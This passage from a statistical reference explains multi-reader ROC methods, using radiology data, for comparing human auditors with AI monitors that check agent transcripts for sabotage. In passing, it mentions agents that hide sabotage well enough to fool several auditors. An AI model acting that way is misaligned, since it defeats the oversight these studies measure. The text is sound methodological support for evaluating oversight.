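variance of the gap = (2/r) × MS(T×R) + 2 × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)

Adding readers shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more cases. A study with 50 auditors and 30 transcripts can therefore still be inconclusive.

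The true difference between Cov2 and Cov3 should not be negative, but its estimate can be. The "max" in the formula replaces a negative estimate with zero, so that noise in the covariances doesn't make the gap look more certain than it would look based on the readers' disagreement alone.

The p-value also depends on how precisely the analyst knows the denominator, which the degrees of freedom express. Hillis's formula for them is:

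df = [MS(T×R) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]² / {MS(T×R)² / [(t − 1)(r − 1)]}

Here t is the number of conditions. MS(T×R) comes from only a few readers, so it is imprecise. If it makes up the whole denominator, five readers and two conditions give 4 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom increase as more of the denominator comes from the covariance term, which the analyst estimates from the cases.

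Obuchowski and Rockette originally used (t − 1)(r − 1) degrees of freedom in every study, which made the test far too cautious. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, from an online textbook, describes a simulation with two equally good conditions in which the original test found no significant differences in 2,000 trials. A test at the 5% level should have found about 100. With Hillis's formula, the test found a significant difference in 5% of trials. In *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods for multiple observer ROC analysis*, Hillis found that the degrees of freedom in the rival Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method could fall close to zero, which made confidence intervals extremely wide. The new formula fixed this problem too.

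### The aortic study, worked through

The radiologist Carolyn Van Dyke supplied the aortic data, which have become a standard teaching example. The two kinds of MRI scan were cine and spin-echo. Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear and 69 did not, and the radiologists rated each patient from 1 (definitely no tear) to 5 (definitely a tear). In oversight research, the patients with a tear correspond to bad cases, those without to benign cases, and the two kinds of scan to two conditions.

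The first analysis by Smith and Hillis gives an average gap of 0.041 in favour of spin-echo. From there the calculation is short:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MS(T) | 5/2 × 0.0406² | 0.004114 |
| MS(T×R) | Half the variance of the five gaps | 0.000948 |
| Cov2 − Cov3 | 0.000312 − 0.000194 | 0.000118 |
| Denominator | 0.000948 + 5 × 0.000118 | 0.001537 |
| F | 0.004114 / 0.001537 | 2.68 |
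| Degrees of freedom | 4 × (0.001537 / 0.000948)² | 10.5 |
| p-value | | 0.13 |

About 60% of the denominator comes from differences among the radiologists' gaps, and 40% comes from chance variation in the cases, which affected all the radiologists. With the original 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value would have been 0.18.

This analysis computes AUC by fitting a smooth *binormal* curve to each radiologist's ratings instead of counting pairs. The fit assumes that some stretching of the rating scale would give the bad and benign cases two bell-shaped distributions. For one radiologist reading spin-echo scans, the fit was degenerate. No threshold gave a true positive rate and a false positive rate that were both strictly between 0 and 1, so the program had no points to determine the curve's shape and returned an AUC of exactly 1. It also printed a warning that recommended the *empirical* AUC,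 which is computed by counting pairs.

With the empirical AUC, the gap is 0.044 and the p-value is 0.0517, much closer to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The change comes more from the other four radiologists than from the one with the degenerate curve, whose gap hardly changes, from 0.030 to 0.026. One of the four has a gap that moves from −0.001 to 0.018, and the largest gap falls from 0.112 to 0.100, so the five gaps are more alike and MS(T×R) drops from 0.00095 to 0.00055.

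The choice of random factors changes the p-value too:

| AUC estimate | Readers | Cases | Gap | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binormal | Random | Random | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Empirical | Random | Random | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| Empirical | Random | Fixed | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Empirical | Fixed | Random | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The results in the last two rows apply only to these particular patients or these particular radiologists. The first two rows are estimates for the same question from the same data, and neither is a mistake. When Smith and Hillis count a rating of 3 or more as a flag, the true positive rate rises from 0.82 to 0.92 (p = 0.02), though this comparison ignores any change in false positives.

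A researcher who hoped to find a difference could choose among these results after seeing them. To prevent this, researchers should write down the estimator, the random factors, the method for the covariances and what they will do if a curve doesn't fit before anyone looks at the scores. For monitors and auditors, the empirical AUC seems the safer default, because some readers may be nearly perfect and others may use only a few values on the scale, and both make degenerate fits more likely.

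The aortic study isn't unusual in this respect. *Multireader, Multicase Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Obuchowski and colleagues, 2004) applied five MRMC methods to three published data sets and found important differences in p-values between fitted and empirical estimates. The paper also warned about the limits of studies with five or six readers when readers vary widely.

Pooling would have been worse than any of these choices. If an analyst paired each radiologist's two readings of a patient but treated the 570 radiologist-patient combinations as independent, the standard error would be about 0.0135 instead of 0.021. The p-value would be about 0.001, so a borderline result would look conclusive.

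### Two related methods and the software

The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method also begins by leaving out one case at a time. It then turns each result into a *pseudovalue*, which stands for that case's contribution to the AUC. *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, from the same textbook, gives the formula:

pseudovalue = K × (AUC with all cases) − (K − 1) × (AUC without this case)

For the first reader in the six-case example, the easy bad case has a pseudovalue of 6 × 0.778 − 5 × 0.667, or about 1.33, and the misleading benign case has one of −0.33. The method then treats the pseudovalues as if they were ordinary measurements and runs an analysis of variance on them, with condition, reader and case as factors.

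Pseudovalues get round the problem that a single case has no AUC, but the theory behind them is weak because they are not really independent observations, since each one depends on the whole set of cases. This has mattered less in practice than critics might expect. Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods*, proved that the two methods give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, covariance method and degrees of freedom. Researchers now often name both methods together. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, left out each of 56 cases in turn to make pseudovalues and described this as part of the Obuchowski-Rockette framework. The Obuchowski-Rockette form is more general because it accepts other covariance estimates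 and has versions for designs in which readers don't all judge every case under every condition.

An empirical AUC is an average over pairs of cases, which makes it a U-statistic. Its variance depends on quantities such as the chance that two readers both rank the same pair correctly, much as Hanley and McNeil's formula for one reader depends on Q₁ and Q₂. A method developed by Gallas, a statistician at the FDA, estimates these quantities from the scores without resampling and without bias. It works only for measures that have an unbiased variance estimate, so it can't handle a fitted binormal curve.

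Hillis (2023), in *Relationship between Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis and Gallas methods*, showed that a version of the Obuchowski-Rockette method produces the same variance estimate as Gallas's method before either corrects for negative values. The two methods still differ in that correction and in their degrees of freedom.

Researchers can run these analyses with existing software. MRMCaov, the free R package that Smith and Hillis describe, takes a table with one row per rating and columns for the reader, condition, case, reference label and score. The user chooses the accuracy measure and can mark readers or cases as fixed. The University of Iowa offers a stand-alone program, OR-DBM MRMC. The FDA's iMRMC program runs Gallas's method, and *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis* used it to compare how well people found lesions in two-dimensional and three-dimensional breast images.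 MRMCaov also has functions for studies with a single reader, but the multi-reader analyses are designed for several readers per condition, so comparing one monitor with a group of auditors requires a modified analysis.

### When two conditions are nearly the same

Suppose a company edits the prompt of a monitor that assists its auditors and wants to know whether the auditors do better with the new version. The two prompts may have nearly the same effect, since most of the prompt edits that Apollo Research tested barely changed the ranking of transcripts. The rule that replaces a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero becomes important in a comparison like this.

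If two conditions are identical, "same condition" and "different condition" mean the same thing, so the true values of Cov2 and Cov3 are equal. Their estimates still differ by chance, and the estimate of Cov2 minus Cov3 is negative about half the time. Without the rule, the analyst would then subtract from the denominator, which would make F too large. If the subtraction is big enough, the estimated variance of the gap is negative and there is no valid test.

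To measure how often the variance estimate is negative, Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, simulated five readers who judged the same cases under two identical conditions, with 5,000 data sets for each setting. Without the rule, the estimate was negative in 3.9% to 4.9% of data sets with 25 bad and 25 benign cases, and in 2.6% to 3.1% with 50 of each. In a wider set of simulations, the rate ranged from about 10% with three readers and 25 cases of each kind to 0.3% with ten readers and 50 of each.

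With the rule, the variance was never negative. In the five-reader simulations, the test wrongly found a difference between identical conditions 3.3% to 4.6% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. The rule therefore makes the test slightly cautious when conditions are identical, but this is a minor drawback given that the test always produces a usable result. When the conditions had equal average AUCs but differed in other ways, the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 was never negative in the five-reader simulations, so the rule made no difference.

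Real conditions are rarely identical, so Hillis also simulated data resembling two published studies, each with four radiologists and about 100 cases. The conditions in these simulations were similar but not identical, and the variance was negative in 0.3% to 4.2% of data sets. Negative variances were about as common with a true AUC difference of 0.04 as with no difference, and slightly more common in some settings. One of the two original studies, which compared newborns' X-rays on film and on a workstation, also had a negative variance when Hillis analysed its actual data without the rule.

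Gallas's method starts from the same variance estimate, so Hillis recommends against using it unless users specify in advance how they will handle a negative value and show by simulation that the whole procedure works. Hillis is the main developer of the competing method, but others can check the arithmetic behind the argument. The objection matters most for small studies of similar conditions. With ten auditors and clearly different conditions, negative estimates should seldom cause the two methods to reach different conclusions.

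A team with pilot data can test its own planned analysis in the same way. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) gives an algorithm, available in MRMCaov, for setting up a simulation that matches the variances and covariances from a real study. The simulated scores are continuous, but many language-model monitors return only a few round numbers, so the team would need to round the simulated scores to match its monitor's before running the test.

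## Comparing one AI monitor with a group of human auditors

The Obuchowski-Rockette test depends on how much each reader's AUC changes between conditions, so every reader has to work under both. When the conditions are "human" and "machine", no reader does. A study with five auditors and one monitor has only one machine AUC, which isn't enough to estimate how much machines vary, so the monitor has to be a fixed factor. The auditors and transcripts can still be random, so researchers can test whether this particular monitor does better than auditors like those in the study on similar transcripts.

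### Treating the monitor's AUC as a constant

A common approach is to use a one-sample t-test to check whether the auditors' average AUC differs from the monitor's AUC, which the test treats as a fixed number. In *Standalone CAD*, Chakraborty explains the problem with this approach using data from mammography. Nine radiologists and one computer-aided detection (CAD) program, which looks for suspicious regions in a scan, rated the same 200 cases, 80 of which had cancer. The radiologists' average AUC was 0.849 and the program's was 0.817. Eight of the nine radiologists did better than the program.

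The variance of the nine radiologists' AUCs is 0.000878, so their average has a standard error of √(0.000878/9), or 0.0099. The gap of 0.032 is 3.2 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.012. In 2013, Hupse and colleagues had used the same test on very similar data, with a measure that also required readers to locate the cancer.

The t-test is valid for a claim about these 200 cases but not about other mammograms, because the program's AUC of 0.817 is itself an estimate. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives it a standard error of about 0.032 with 80 cancers and 120 healthy cases, which is as large as the gap. The program might easily have reached 0.85 on another 200 cases.

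### Subtracting the monitor's AUC

Hillis had already worked out how to compare a group of readers with a fixed value while allowing for the sampling of cases. Chakraborty makes that method usable here by subtracting the machine's AUC from each human's AUC on the same cases:

dⱼ = AUCⱼ − AUC₀

The subscript j stands for a human reader and 0 for the machine. The model for the differences is:

dⱼ = Δ + Rⱼ + εⱼ

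Δ is the average advantage of humans over the machine. Rⱼ is the reader effect, with variance σ²(R), and εⱼ is the error, as in the Obuchowski-Rockette model. If humans and the machine are equally good, Δ is zero, which is a fixed value.

To get the standard error, suppose that each difference has error variance Var and that any two readers' differences have error covariance Cov2. With J readers, the variance of the average difference is:

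[σ²(R) + Var + (J − 1) × Cov2] / J = [σ²(R) + Var − Cov2] / J + Cov2

The observed variance of the J differences, MS(R), has an expected value of σ²(R) + Var − Cov2. The minus sign is there because, as in the two-condition test, shared luck doesn't spread the differences apart. Substituting MS(R) gives the squared standard error:

SE² = MS(R)/J + Cov2

The t-test uses only the first term. Subtracting the same machine AUC from all nine human AUCs doesn't change their spread, so MS(R) is still 0.000878. The analyst estimates Cov2 with the jackknife, recomputing the machine's AUC along with the humans' and subtracting again each time. In the mammography data, Cov2 is 0.000924:

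| | Ignoring the sampling of cases | Counting it |
|---|---|---|
| MS(R)/J | 0.000098 | 0.000098 |
| Cov2 | Left out | 0.000924 |
| Standard error | 0.0099 | 0.032 |
| Degrees of freedom | 8 | 878 |
| 95% interval for human minus machine | 0.009 to 0.055 | −0.031 to 0.094 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.32 |

About nine tenths of the variance comes from the cases. With an unlimited number of radiologists, the standard error would fall only from 0.032 to 0.030, so a more precise estimate would require more mammograms. The 878 degrees of freedom reflect the size of the covariance term, not the size of the study.

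Cov2 is large because all nine differences contain the same machine AUC. It equals the machine's sampling variance, plus the covariance between two humans, minus twice the covariance between a human and the machine. In these data, that is roughly 0.0010 + 0.0004 − 0.0005. Averaging over nine radiologists reduces their sampling error but not the machine's. The subtracted term is larger, and the comparison more precise, when the same cases are hard for both humans and the machine. A probe that reads activations may make errors on quite different transcripts from the ones that fool auditors, which would make its comparison with them less precise.

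MS(R) includes both the variance in radiologists' skill and error, although Chakraborty's results list it as the variance in skill. Subtracting the error, Var − Cov2, leaves about 0.0004, so the standard deviation of true skill is closer to 0.02 than to the observed 0.03.

The same formula applies to the example at the start of this reference, where five auditors have an average AUC of 0.80 and a language model has 0.84. Suppose that auditors' true skill has a standard deviation of 0.05, and that sampling errors have a correlation of 0.43 between two auditors and 0.3 between an auditor and the model. With 50 bad and 50 benign transcripts, the standard error of the gap is about 0.046. The 95% interval runs from about 0.05 in the auditors' favour to 0.13 in the model's, so a gap of 0.04 would be very weak evidence about which is better.

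### Copying the monitor's ratings

Kooi and colleagues tried another solution in 2016, when they compared a neural network with four radiologists on 398 mammogram regions. Their software required ratings from each reader under two conditions, so they entered the network's ratings four times, as if from four machine readers, and paired each copy with a radiologist. Chakraborty recounts that Karssemeijer, one of the researchers, asked several ROC experts whether this was valid, and that they thought it probably was but weren't sure.

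Copying the ratings gives a valid p-value. In the nine-radiologist data, it gives exactly the same F-statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value as subtracting the AUCs. The variance formula for two conditions becomes (2/9) × 0.000439 + 2 × (0.000724 − 0.000262), which is again 0.00102.

The separate variance components are wrong, however. The copied analysis estimates the variance in radiologists' general skill as zero, even though their AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. In the model, general skill is only what a reader carries into both conditions, and identical copies of a machine all perform the same, whichever radiologists they are paired with. The Cov2 of 0.000724 is also misleading because it averages the covariance between different radiologists with the covariance between copies of the machine, which is just the machine's own variance. For one measure of how well readers located cancers,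 the estimated variance of the reader-by-condition effect was even negative.

Chakraborty therefore warns against using the copied analysis to plan the size of a new study, because that calculation requires the correct components. The subtraction method is no harder to use, since Chakraborty's free R package, RJafroc, includes it. In simulations where humans and machines were equally good, the subtraction method's false positive rate was as expected.

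### Monitors that change between runs

Chakraborty treats the CAD program's AUC as fixed for a given set of cases. The program doesn't always give the same output for the same case, but Chakraborty argues that its output varies less than a single radiologist's repeated readings, which vary less than readings by different radiologists.

Variance between the program's runs can't be ignored just because it is smaller than the variance between radiologists. The formula divides the variance between radiologists by nine, but it doesn't divide the variance between runs because the program is run only once. If the program's AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.01, that would add as much uncertainty as the differences among the nine radiologists.

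Researchers also have less reason to assume that variation between runs is tiny for a language model than for a CAD program, as Ayyagari's repeated runs showed. The effect on an AUC may still be small, but researchers can check by running the monitor several times. For a probe, they would need to measure variation between retrainings.

The remedy is to run or retrain the monitor m times, average the m AUCs, and add a third term:

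SE² = MS(R)/J + Cov2 + S²/m

S² is the variance of the monitor's AUC across runs or retrainings on the same transcripts. The tissue-slide classifiers described earlier had a standard deviation of 0.023 across random seeds, so their S² would be about 0.00053. In the mammography comparison, a machine that varied this much would raise the standard error from 0.032 to 0.039 if the researchers trained it once, or to 0.034 if they trained it five times. Estimating S² takes at least two runs, and an estimate from two or three is very rough.

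With language models, the formula may count some noise twice. If chance affects each transcript's score separately, the jackknife already measures part of this noise, because leaving out a transcript also leaves out the noise in its score. Adding S²/m then makes the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. An exact version would estimate the machine's part of Cov2 from pairs of different runs. Retraining a probe, however, can raise or lower its performance on all transcripts at once, and the jackknife can't detect this by leaving out one transcript at a time.

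Researchers should average the AUCs rather than the scores, unless they plan to average scores in deployment too. Averaging scores creates an ensemble, which is a different monitor. Whether they need the third term depends on their claim. A company that has trained one probe and will deploy that exact probe can leave the term out, but researchers making a claim about a training recipe need to include it.

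### Showing that a monitor is no worse

Companies will often want an AI monitor because it is cheaper and faster than human auditors, so it may only need to be about as good. A p-value of 0.32 means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, so it doesn't show that the monitor is about as good as the auditors.

To test for *noninferiority*, researchers first choose a margin, the largest shortfall in AUC they would accept. They can conclude that the monitor is noninferior if the whole 95% interval for human AUC minus machine AUC lies below the margin. In the mammography data, the interval runs from −0.031 to 0.094. With a margin of 0.05, the study doesn't show that the program is noninferior, because the radiologists' AUC could be higher by as much as 0.094. It also doesn't show that the program is worse, because the interval includes zero.

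The p-value of 0.32 for AUC does not prove that the program and the radiologists performed equally well. The program was substantially weaker on another measure in the same study. At a false positive rate of 20%, it located 59% of the cancers and the radiologists located 71%. This difference is significant even after accounting for the sampling of cases (p = 0.042).

The same noninferiority margin is relatively more lenient when the human auditors are more accurate. If the auditors have an AUC of 0.80, they misrank 20% of pairs of bad and benign transcripts, and a margin of 0.05 allows the monitor to misrank up to 25%. If they have an AUC of 0.95, they misrank 5%, and the same margin allows the monitor to misrank up to 10%, twice as many. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the scores, since almost any monitor is noninferior at some margin.

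Noninferiority is a weaker claim than equivalence, which requires the interval to stay within the margin on both sides. With enough cases, a monitor can be significantly worse than auditors and still noninferior, because the interval can exclude zero while staying within the margin.

### What radiologists have done

The largest early test was *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019), which combined nine earlier reader studies from seven countries. Its 101 radiologists had made 28,296 readings of 2,652 mammography exams, or about 280 each, so nobody had read more than a fraction of the exams. The AI system scored all of them. Van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, had 18 radiologists each read all of 240 three-dimensional breast exams. Their main question was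 whether AI assistance helped, but they also compared the AI system alone with the average unaided radiologist. Both studies used a margin of 0.05:

| Data | Humans | Cases | AUC, machine minus humans (95% interval) | Noninferior at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty | 9 | 200 | −0.032 (−0.094 to 0.031) | Not shown |
| van Winkel and colleagues | 18 | 240 | 0.007 (−0.048 to 0.062) | Yes, just |
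| *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* | 101 | 2,652 | 0.026 (−0.003 to 0.055) | Yes |

Van Winkel and colleagues' result narrowly passed the test for noninferiority, with a lower limit of −0.048 when −0.051 would have failed. They had twice as many radiologists as Chakraborty's data set but only slightly more cases, and their interval is a little narrower. They report the finding as "statistically non-inferior (*p* = 0.8115)", but that p-value fits the ordinary test for a difference. From their interval, a noninferiority test would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. They later describe the AI system's performance as equivalent to the radiologists', but the data don't show equivalence at the same margin because the upper limit is 0.062.

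Recruiting many readers doesn't help if the analysis merges their ratings. For *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues (2023) recruited 204 radiologists from 11 countries to read mammograms and two kinds of chest image. Each radiologist chose to read 20, 50 or 80 images of a given type. For each image, the researchers compared the median of the radiologists' ratings with the average score from several commercial AI models. The AUC was 0.96 for the radiologists' combined ratings and 0.87 for the models' combined scores.

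In MRMC terms, this study compared one panel with one ensemble. A panel's median rating is often more accurate than a typical member's, so 0.96 may overstate how well an average radiologist would do. Arzamasov and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out variability between radiologists, so their confidence intervals apply only to this group, even though it is large.

They also call AI noninferior to some groups of radiologists without stating a margin, apparently because the differences were not significant. One of these groups was radiologists with up to a year of experience reading fluorography, a kind of chest image used in screening. The AI models' AUC was 0.83, which was 0.13 below the radiologists' 0.96 (p = 0.25). The radiologists' AUC came from only 14 images, too few to rule out a large shortfall for AI.

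*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, makes the opposite mistake. It describes an AI system as "significantly higher" than consultant radiologists, but the difference in AUC was 0.02, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05 and a p-value of 0.21. This result doesn't show that the AI system was better, though it would support a claim of noninferiority at a margin of 0.05 if the study had set that margin in advance.

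Using more cases is the surest way to narrow these intervals, and some newer studies have many more. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service.

Even so, results from one set of mammograms may not carry over to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies in which AI read mammograms alone. The average AUC was 0.890, but the paper estimates that the AUC in a new screening programme could plausibly be between 0.731 and 0.960. Only three of the 14 studies also reported a human AUC. The AI's AUC was higher by 0.026 in the 101-radiologist study and by 0.06 in a Korean study, but lower by 0.10 in another.

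Ciurescu and colleagues therefore decline to compare their pooled AUC with a human figure from elsewhere, and accept only comparisons made within one study. The same rule should apply to oversight research. If a monitor scores 0.90 in one paper and auditors score 0.80 in another, the auditors may have had harder transcripts. The subtraction method also requires the monitor and the auditors to read the same cases, because otherwise the chance variation in which cases were drawn does not cancel.

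### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Researchers who want to replace people with a language model sometimes use a different test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced it for tasks without reference labels, such as rating the quality of a summary. It requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough.

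The analyst sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's label agrees better with the labels of the remaining people. A tie counts as a win for both. The analyst then uses a paired t-test over the items to check whether the model's share of wins is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The analyst repeats this for each person, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it passes against at least half of them.

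The margin ε resembles a noninferiority margin, but it applies to agreement with people, not accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categorical answers, a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority's answer. If most auditors miss a piece of sabotage, a monitor that also misses it scores better than one that catches it. A model that copied the majority of the raters in *The Compliance Gap* would have scored perfectly on agreement and been wrong about all 15 compliant sessions.

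Agreement can still be a good guide to accuracy if people's mistakes are independent, because the majority is then usually right. Calderon and colleagues assume this in their simulations, where each annotator sometimes gives a random label instead of the true one. The assumption is much less plausible for sabotage, since an agent that hides its actions well is likely to fool several auditors in the same way.

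Rare categories cause another problem, because a model can pass the test by giving the common label very often. In one data set of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 also gave it very often and passed the test on consistency, while other models did much worse. Yet across the whole data set, Mistral-v3's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. If sabotage were rare, a monitor that called every transcript benign would usually agree with auditors, but its AUC would be 0.5. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

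The test also differs from an MRMC analysis in how it treats people. Each t-test treats the items as random but applies to only one person, and the final step just counts how many people the model passed against. With three people, that proportion can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The calculation doesn't account for the uncertainty from having chosen those three people.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for data in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's, and checks whether the panel's agreement falls by more than a margin. The default margin allows disagreement to rise by up to 10% with the panel size used for calibration. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets, and the models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations with the default prompt. The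 share rose to 47.3% when they picked the best of five prompting techniques for each combination. Some of that increase may come from choosing the technique after seeing the results, but the increase suggests that a pass applies to a model with a particular prompt, not to the model in general.

These tests make sense when human judgement defines the right answer, as in many quality ratings. When researchers have planted the bad behaviour, they know which transcripts are bad and can measure accuracy directly. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for data with known answers, and recommend it for testing whether a model outperforms people. This version sets ε to zero, so the model gets no allowance for being cheaper.

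## Study designs, reference labels and equal conditions

For a given number of auditors and transcripts, a study is most precise when every auditor reads every transcript under every condition. This takes a lot of reading and is impossible for some comparisons, so researchers often divide the auditors or the transcripts among conditions. The division determines which AUCs share readers or cases, and therefore which of the three covariances in the Obuchowski-Rockette model are zero.

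### Five ways to divide the reading

Hillis and Schartz describe five balanced designs, shown here with oversight examples:

| Design | Oversight example | Covariances that vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial | Six auditors read the same 100 transcripts, alone and again with a monitor's help | None |
| Readers split between conditions | Six auditors trained on one review tool and six trained on another read the same 100 transcripts | Cov1, because nobody works under both conditions |
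| Cases split between conditions | Six auditors read 100 transcripts from agents that write out their reasoning and 100 from agents that don't | Cov1 and Cov3, because the conditions share no transcripts |
| Cases split between readers | Six auditors each read their own 50 transcripts, alone and with help | Cov2 and Cov3, because no two auditors share transcripts |
| Mixed | Two groups of three auditors each read their group's own 70 transcripts, alone and with help | None within a group, all three between groups |

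Researchers split readers or cases between conditions when they have no alternative. In radiology, two scans may deliver too much radiation for one patient to have both. In oversight, a single agent run either includes written reasoning or doesn't. Researchers can also choose to split cases between readers or use mixed groups, which reduces the work for each reader but requires more cases.

The variance of the gap shows what each design costs. In a factorial design with r readers, it is:

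variance of the gap = (2/r) × [V + Var − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

V is the variance of the reader-specific effect (τR)ᵢⱼ, and Var is the error variance. Splitting cases between conditions removes Cov1 and Cov3, the two terms that reduce the variance, because a hard batch no longer affects both conditions. Splitting cases between readers removes Cov2, because an unlucky draw of transcripts for one auditor no longer affects the others. Splitting readers between conditions replaces Cov1 with Cov3 and adds the variance in readers' general skill to the bracket, because one condition might get the better auditors.

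The values used earlier make this concrete. Suppose an AUC from 100 transcripts has an error variance of 0.002, the three correlations are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.30, V is 0.0002, and auditors' skill has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of transcripts, the five examples in the table give:

| Design | Auditors | Transcripts | Total readings | Standard error of the gap |
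|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | 6 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.030 |
| Readers split between conditions | 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.042 |
| Cases split between conditions | 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.047 |
| Cases split between readers | 6 | 300 | 600 | 0.029 |
| Mixed | 6 | 140 | 840 | 0.029 |

Giving each auditor separate transcripts halves the reading and triples the number of transcripts. It also leaves fewer degrees of freedom, because the uncertainty is estimated only from the spread of six auditors' gaps. The 95% interval therefore extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the gap, compared with about 2.04 in the factorial design. This makes the interval about a fifth wider, even though the standard errors are nearly the same.

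Hillis and Schartz made a similar comparison using data from the MRI study of aortic tears. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a factorial study would need eight readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings. If each reader worked under only one condition, the study would need 20 readers and 135 cases, or 2,700 readings. That is only 26% more readings, but two and a half times as many readers. Recruiting the extra readers could be harder than getting the extra readings done if the auditors need security clearance or specialist knowledge.

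### Long transcripts and separate cases

Medical images suit the factorial design because doctors can read them quickly. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of how much readers differ, and in 75 of them every reader interpreted every image. These studies had a median of four readers and 47 patients. In a larger study, *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* (Segeroth, Vosshenrich and colleagues, 2026), six doctors each read 119 heart scans twice. A typical reading took less than half a minute, so a typical doctor could finish all 238 readings in under two hours.

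An agent transcript may contain hundreds of commands and the files they changed, so an auditor might need half an hour to read one. At that rate, reading 100 transcripts twice takes 100 hours, and assigning the auditor only 50 of them halves the time. In *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, Wen and Gallas (2023) also leave out some readings because marking up pathology slides can take too long for every reader to do every slide. They show how to separate reader variance from case variance when the pattern of missing readings is irregular. Their method is for measurements, not AUCs, and one of the three standard ways of dividing up the variation (Type III) proved unreliable.

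Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, used separate cases to compare an algorithm with people. They wanted an algorithm that could replace human readers in judging how much detail fast MRI scans preserve. Each trial showed two synthetic brain images, one with a short line added and one with a pair of dots, and the task was to pick the one with the dots. The share of correct answers in such a task equals the AUC.

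Four trained readers who were not doctors each took 160 image pairs that no other reader saw. They judged their pairs in four tests, covering two scanning speeds and two ways of reconstructing the image. This made 2,560 readings, compared with 10,240 if everyone had read all 640 pairs in every test. Yu and colleagues had chosen these numbers after a pilot study with three readers and 50 pairs. They counted the algorithm as similar to people if the whole interval for the difference lay within 0.1 of zero:

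| Scan and reconstruction | Human readers | Algorithm | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 times faster, conventional | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.043 (−0.008 to 0.095) |
| 4.9 times faster, neural network | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.029 (−0.008 to 0.066) |
| 16.4 times faster, conventional | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.065 (0.034 to 0.095) |
| 16.4 times faster, neural network | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.003 (−0.019 to 0.024) |

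The algorithm passed all four similarity tests, but the margin of 0.1 was generous. In the third test, the algorithm was significantly better than the human readers and still counted as similar to them. In the fourth, people were right 96% of the time, so even a perfect algorithm could not have exceeded the upper margin. Yu and colleagues defend the margin as suitable for a proof of concept, partly because radiologists' AUCs in an earlier study ranged from 0.631 to 0.905.

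Giving each auditor separate transcripts also simplifies the comparison of one monitor with a group of auditors. The monitor can score all the transcripts, and researchers can subtract its AUC on each auditor's transcripts from that auditor's AUC. These differences don't share monitor errors, so the covariance that dominated the mammography comparison disappears. An ordinary t-test on the differences then accounts for both auditors and transcripts, as long as the monitor is fixed and no shared task or other source links the auditors' batches.

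### Auditors with and without a monitor's help

A monitor can help an auditor by showing its warnings from the start, or only after the auditor has given a score. The FDA recommends a different study design for each.

If the warnings come afterwards, a *sequential* design is enough. The auditor scores a transcript alone, sees the monitor's output and then scores the transcript again. This needs only one session, and it reduces the noise from changes in the auditor's judgement because the two scores are minutes apart. But the second score also benefits from extra time on the transcript. An auditor who knows the monitor's output is coming may put less effort into the first score or hold back from flagging anything, which makes the monitor look more useful. To discourage this, the FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases to get no second reading, and telling the reader which cases these are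 only after the first score.

If the warnings are visible from the start, the FDA recommends a *crossover*, in which each auditor reads half the transcripts with the warnings and half without, then later reads them all again with the conditions swapped. If auditors perform better in the second session, both conditions benefit equally. The FDA advises at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the cases, and asks for supporting data if the gap is shorter.

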